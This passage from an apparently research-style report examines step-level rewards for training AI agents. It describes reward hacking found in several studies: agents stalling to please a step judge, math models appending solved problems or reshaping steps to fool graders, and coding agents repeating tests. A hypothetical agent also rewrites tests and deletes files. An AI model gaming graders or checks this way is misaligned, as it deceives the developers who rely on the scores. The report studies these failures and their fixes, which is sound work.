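- **Self-distillation:** no reward at all. The agent learned to match the word-by-word predictions of a frozen copy of the untrained model, which had extra information. In one version this was the reference answer, and in the other it was a suggestion for the next action.

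Gemini 3.8 Flash judged each turn three times as +1, 0 or −1, and the training used the average. Gemini 3.1 Pro and some automatic checks scored the finished edits, so the step judge and the outcome judge were different models. In the two schemes with step marks, the credit for a turn was:

credit = outcome advantage + weight × (turn's mark − average mark at that turn) ÷ standard deviation of marks at that turn

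The average and standard deviation came from the other attempts at the same task. The table shows results on the test tasks.

| Training scheme | Fine Cut score | Score on all tasks | Attempts cut off unfinished | Turns per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% | 41.7 |
| Outcome only | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% | 45.1 |
| Fixed weight | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% | 82.4 |
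| Decayed weight | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% | 56.9 |
| Self-distillation, reference answers | 0.162 | 0.277 | 1.5% | 41.1 |
| Self-distillation, suggestions | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.0% | 11.8 |

With the fixed weight, the step marks kept rising, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. The trained agent made 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 under outcome reward alone. It often gathered evidence until its budget ran out and submitted no result. On the shot-choosing tasks it scored 0.482, below the untrained model's 0.657 and about the same as an agent would get by selecting every shot.

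The judge's instructions may explain this. A turn could earn +1 by finding new relevant information, while routine file operations earned 0, so looking at another frame could earn more than saving the result. The repetition penalty applied only when the agent ran the same command with matching output three turns in a row, so small variations would avoid it. Fan, Zheng and colleagues' shopping agent had a similar incentive and learned to browse more and buy less.

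This failure didn't depend on adding up thousands of small rewards, because the formula compares each turn with the same turn in other attempts, which cancels any bonus that every attempt receives. But the step part of the credit ignores a turn's later consequences, so the twentieth look at the film could earn a good mark even if it left too few turns to finish the edit. Only the outcome part reflected the missing edit, and it lowered the credit for every turn equally.

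Step marks still helped on Fine Cut with the fixed weight. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because Fine Cut attempts contain plenty of both positive and negative turns, which makes giving every turn the same credit more misleading. In the untrained model's Fine Cut attempts, the judge marked 16.7% of turns positive and 35.8% negative. On the other tasks, positive turns outnumbered negative ones by more than three to one.

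Fading out the step marks kept much of this benefit and avoided most of the unfinished attempts. However, the researchers chose when to fade the marks after seeing the fixed-weight run, and started the run with fading from a copy of the fixed-weight run at update 20. A developer training a new agent wouldn't know in advance when the marks would stop helping. Each scheme also had only one training run, and only 26 of the test tasks were Fine Cut tasks.

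The self-distillation results show that detailed feedback isn't enough by itself. Self-distillation gave the agent a target for every word, but neither version improved the agent much, and the one with suggestions left it almost unable to do the task.

### Three exploits in mathematics

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found three other exploits while training a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. Without access to the right answer, their grader marked each step of a solution as correct or incorrect, then judged the whole solution. The model learned a different exploit depending on how the researchers turned these marks into a reward.

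In the simplest version, the reward was the final verdict:

reward = 1 if the grader accepts the solution, 0 if it doesn't

The model learned to attempt the given problem, then append an unrelated problem that it could already solve. The grader judged the appended problem and gave full marks, and nothing in the reward formula required the accepted solution to answer the original question. With two of the graders, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on real tests fell to almost zero. The researchers stopped this by giving no reward unless the response had exactly one final answer and nothing after it. Because the exploit relied on the grader's verdict, training against a grader without step marks also collapsed, though it took about 400 training steps.

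A second formula added the share of steps that the grader accepted:

reward = 0.6 × verdict + 0.4 × (correct steps ÷ all steps)

The averaging incentive described earlier in this section led the model to split simple arithmetic into many small steps. One problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later. If the grader rejects three steps in each version, the accepted share rises from 84% to 92%, which adds about 0.03 to the reward without fixing any of the rejected steps. Long solutions also made the grader less accurate, so it missed more of the errors.

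A third formula pushed the model in the opposite direction. Each correct step earned 1 divided by the number of steps in the solution:

step reward = +1 or −1 ÷ number of steps

The training algorithm then compared each step's reward with the average over all steps in the group. If most solutions have ten correct steps, each step gets a reward of 0.1 and the average is close to 0.1, so those steps get almost no credit. A solution written as one giant step gets a reward of 1, far above the average. The model began writing its solutions as single steps, and the grader usually approved them.

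A coding agent could do much the same, because it decides how to divide its work into actions. It could split one edit into ten small edits, or put a morning's commands into one script and receive a single grade. A reward that depends on the number of steps therefore needs a definition of a step that the agent can't easily change.

With the answer-format rules in place, Rahman and colleagues used the grader's final verdict as the reward and reached an average of 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for training on the correct answers. The grader explained its judgement of every step before giving the verdict, but the model received only the verdict. When they added step marks selectively, the average on three of the tests rose from 41.1% to 44.0%. In that version, a step in a well-scored solution got credit only if the grader accepted it, and a step in a poorly scored solution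 got blame only if the grader rejected it.

### Ritual repetition

Coding agents have found similar ways to satisfy a machine judge. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained agents on software repair and command-line work. Each attempt followed a plan with stages, such as reproducing a bug or testing a fix. A stage earned +1 if it met its goals and −1 if it didn't. Programs checked some of the goals, and a language model judged the rest.

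The agent learned what the researchers call ritualistic behaviour. For example, if a goal required repeated attempts at a fix, the agent could run the same test command several times without changing the code, and the judge could count this as persistence.

The researchers responded with automatic checks for six patterns, including a third consecutive run of the same command, commands that only wait or print fixed text, and turns with no action. An action that matches a pattern gets −1, and any other action gets 0. Passing the checks earns nothing, so they don't give the agent another reward to exploit.

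In a test with 30 training steps, the agent fixed 56.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified when trained with the penalties and 49.4% when trained without them. It almost never repeated commands with the penalties, but without them it repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model. The untrained model fixed 44.0% of the bugs, so even the agent that exploited the judge improved, and a developer who looked only at the final scores could easily have missed the problem.

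The stage marks also have less influence when an attempt fails. Leaving the penalties aside, and counting a passed task as +1 and a failed one as −1:

step reward in a successful attempt = 1 + 0.5 × stage mark

step reward in a failed attempt = −1 + 0.2 × stage mark

Steps in successful attempts earn 0.5 or 1.5, and steps in failed ones earn −1.2 or −0.8, so even the highest-graded step in a failed attempt earns less than the lowest-graded step in a successful one. The researchers use the stage marks only when no attempt in a group succeeds or at least 75% do. Otherwise, they use the outcome alone.

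This limit offers little protection when every attempt fails, which is most likely on hard, long tasks. The algorithm subtracts the average reward for the stage, then divides by the standard deviation. If half the steps earn −0.8 and half earn −1.2, the average is −1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The division undoes the reduction to 0.2, and the stage judge alone determines which steps the agent learns to repeat.

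The automatic checks also cover only tricks the researchers thought of. The billing agent could avoid the repetition rules by making a trivial edit between two test runs, and its rewritten test would break none of the six rules. The rules can also penalise sensible behaviour, such as waiting for a slow database copy to finish.

### Paying for progress only once

Another approach is to change what the developer rewards. In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to inspect a series of images, record what they found and use it later. A program measured progress as the share of the task's subgoals for which the agent had valid evidence. The researchers compared a reward for the agent's current progress at each step with a reward for the change in progress.

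The difference would be very large in a long episode. Suppose the billing task has ten subgoals, and the agent completes the first at step 300. If the developer rewards total progress at every step, that subgoal earns 0.1 per step from 300 to 3,000, or about 270 in total. The agent can then gain more by prolonging the episode than by completing the other nine subgoals. If the developer rewards only the change in progress, the first subgoal earns 0.1 once.

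Write Φ₀ for progress at the start and Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on for progress after each step. Over an episode of *T* steps, the rewards for change add up to:

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_T₋₁) = Φ_T − Φ₀

Every progress value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel (a telescoping sum). Since progress lies between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 1, however long the episode is. An agent that undoes a subgoal and completes it again loses 0.1 and then regains it.

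In tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, rewarding the change was better than rewarding progress held, which did slightly worse than no progress reward.

| Progress reward | Fully completed, 500 test episodes | Fully completed, 200 new episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Change in progress | 25.8% | 15.5% |
| None | 23.8% | 12.5% |
| Progress held | 22.6% | 12.0% |

The lead over training without a progress reward is small, at ten episodes out of 500. The agents also took only about 15 actions per episode, so they had little time to gain from waiting. The gap might be much larger at 3,000 steps, but nobody has measured it.

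Chen, Qin and colleagues base this reward on potential-based shaping, which they trace to work by Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999. In its standard form, the developer adds the change in progress to the outcome reward and sets progress to zero when the episode ends. The extra rewards then add up to −Φ₀, where Φ₀ is the progress at the start. This sum is the same for every attempt from the same starting point, so it doesn't change how the attempts rank by total reward. This holds even with a bad grader, because any reward for imaginary progress cancels out by the end of the episode. If later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step, the same cancellation works when the extra reward is γ × progress after the step − progress before it.

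This protection has two limits. First, *ViStep-RL* doesn't reset progress to zero, so the total reward reflects the agent's final progress. An agent that fooled the checking program could still gain up to 1, though that is far less than the 30 in the earlier example. Second, the protection works only if the algorithm counts all later rewards when it credits an action. Methods that credit each step only with its own mark, as in the video-editing study, would subtract the undeserved reward from the last step and leave the earlier step's credit in place.

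### Where step rewards helped

Other studies have found clear benefits from step rewards, as Liu and colleagues did in their household and shopping tests. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added the average of several machine votes on a step to the outcome reward. The score rose from 0.19 to 0.25 for an agent that solved mathematics problems with tools, and from 0.31 to 0.33 for one that operated desktop software, although the desktop score was measured on tasks from the agent's training set. Desktop episodes had at most 30 steps.

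How the developer combines the rewards can matter more than whether the grader is accurate. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, trained agents to answer questions with a search engine. Their grader was right only 61.3% of the time on their own test of step grading. They combined its score, between 0 and 1, with an outcome of 0 or 1:

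step reward = step score + outcome − 1

A step that scores 0.9 earns a reward of 0.9 in a successful attempt and −0.1 in a failed one. No step in a failed attempt can earn a positive reward. Training with these rewards averaged 0.491 on three sets of questions, compared with 0.384 for using the raw step scores, 0.446 for adding all the step scores to the outcome, and 0.436 for rescaling their total. On a wider set of seven tests, the best small model trained this way averaged 0.375, compared with 0.327 for the best method that used only outcomes.

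The agent eventually made only one search per question, so these results barely test the effect of length. In a long successful attempt, the step rewards could add up to far more than the outcome reward. With an average step score of 0.5, they would total about 1,000 over 2,000 steps and 1,500 over 3,000. The formula prevents the agent from gaining reward through failed attempts, but it could still encourage it to prolong successful ones.

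Simple rules can also replace the machine judge. In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026) used programs to check facts such as whether an equation holds or a quotation matches its source. The step rewards in one attempt can't total more than 1. A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way correctly answered 60.2% of questions on HotpotQA, which requires facts from several articles, compared with 57.7% under outcome reward alone. They trained on outcomes alone for the first 50 updates and then added step rewards, the reverse of the order that worked in video editing. The best schedule may depend on the grader, since an agent has less room to exploit a fixed check than a language model's grade.

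Short training runs can also make a step reward look safer than it is. In the video-editing study, outcomes got worse only after update 30, and in one of the mathematics studies, the model took about 400 training steps to learn to exploit the grader. Developers need to measure outcomes throughout training with a grader that doesn't supply the reward.

### Which fixes have faced long episodes

| Fix | Tested by | Length of the episodes |
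|---|---|---|
| Fading out the step marks | Zhao and colleagues | 57 turns on average after training; limit of 100 |
| Limiting stage rewards in failed attempts, and penalising known tricks | Wang, Friedland and colleagues | About 17 steps on average in a sample of training attempts |
| Withholding positive reward from failed attempts | Xu, Li and colleagues | One search per question by the end |
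| Rewarding the change in progress | Chen, Qin and colleagues | About 15 actions |

Fading out the step marks has therefore been tested on the longest episodes, but the billing episode is still 30 times as long as the limit in that study. The limit may also have made the problem easier to notice, because an agent with no limit might keep checking for thousands of steps and eventually submit good work, at great expense.

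Another possible fix is to retrain the grader as the agent changes. A person could review recent billing episodes, find the rewritten tests that the grader had approved, and add them to its training data. The agent would then have to find a new weakness. Rahman and colleagues kept their grader fixed, but suggest training it together with the model in future work. Each retraining would need new labels, which would add to the grader's cost, and the grader could lose its ability to recognise earlier tricks. None of the experiments in this section tests whether retraining prevents reward hacking in long episodes.

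Fixes that rely on the outcome also lose part of the benefit of step grading. Once the step marks fade to zero, nothing in the reward discourages the billing agent from deleting the invoices, because the tests still pass. Withholding reward from failed attempts doesn't help either, since the billing attempt succeeded. Under Xu, Li and colleagues' formula, the deletion would earn no less than 0 in that attempt, though it could still count against the agent if other steps earned more. Rule-based penalties don't have this limitation, but someone must know in advance that deleting the folder is wrong.

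### What the agents may have learned to pursue

These experiments also bear on whether step grading changes the goals an agent learns. Outcome grading rewards any goal that leads to a pass, including the goal of simply getting the tests to pass. Step grading may narrow the range of rewarded goals, because fewer goals lead to acceptable behaviour at all 3,000 steps. Alternatively, the agent may learn to please the grader, since that goal fits every mark it receives, including the mistaken ones.

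The results don't show whether the agents learned goals or only habits, because they measure behaviour. The video editor trained with a fixed weight kept gathering evidence on the test tasks, where the step judge's marks no longer affected it. It might have learned a goal of appearing thorough, but training could also have produced a habit of looking at more frames. Neither that habit nor the mathematics model's appending of solved problems requires the model to represent a grader. Good results are just as ambiguous, since the editor with the best Fine Cut score may have learned to aim for better edits or may have learned more useful habits.

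Researchers could test for grader-pleasing by telling the billing agent that the grader reads only its descriptions of its actions, not the files. If the agent then wrote more flattering descriptions and worse code, that would suggest it was aiming for good marks. If nothing changed, it might be aiming to write good software, or it might be following habits that the new information didn't affect. Testing it on unfamiliar tasks, where those habits no longer produced good work, could help distinguish these two explanations.

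To test the narrowing idea, researchers would need two agents with equally good outcomes, only one of which was trained with step grades. They could then give both agents chances to take harmful shortcuts that neither grader would detect. If the agent trained with step grades took fewer, that would be evidence of narrowing, but only if the shortcuts differed from those the step grader had penalised. Otherwise, the agent might just have learned to avoid those particular actions. Both tests are harder to interpret if the agents can recognise that they are being tested.
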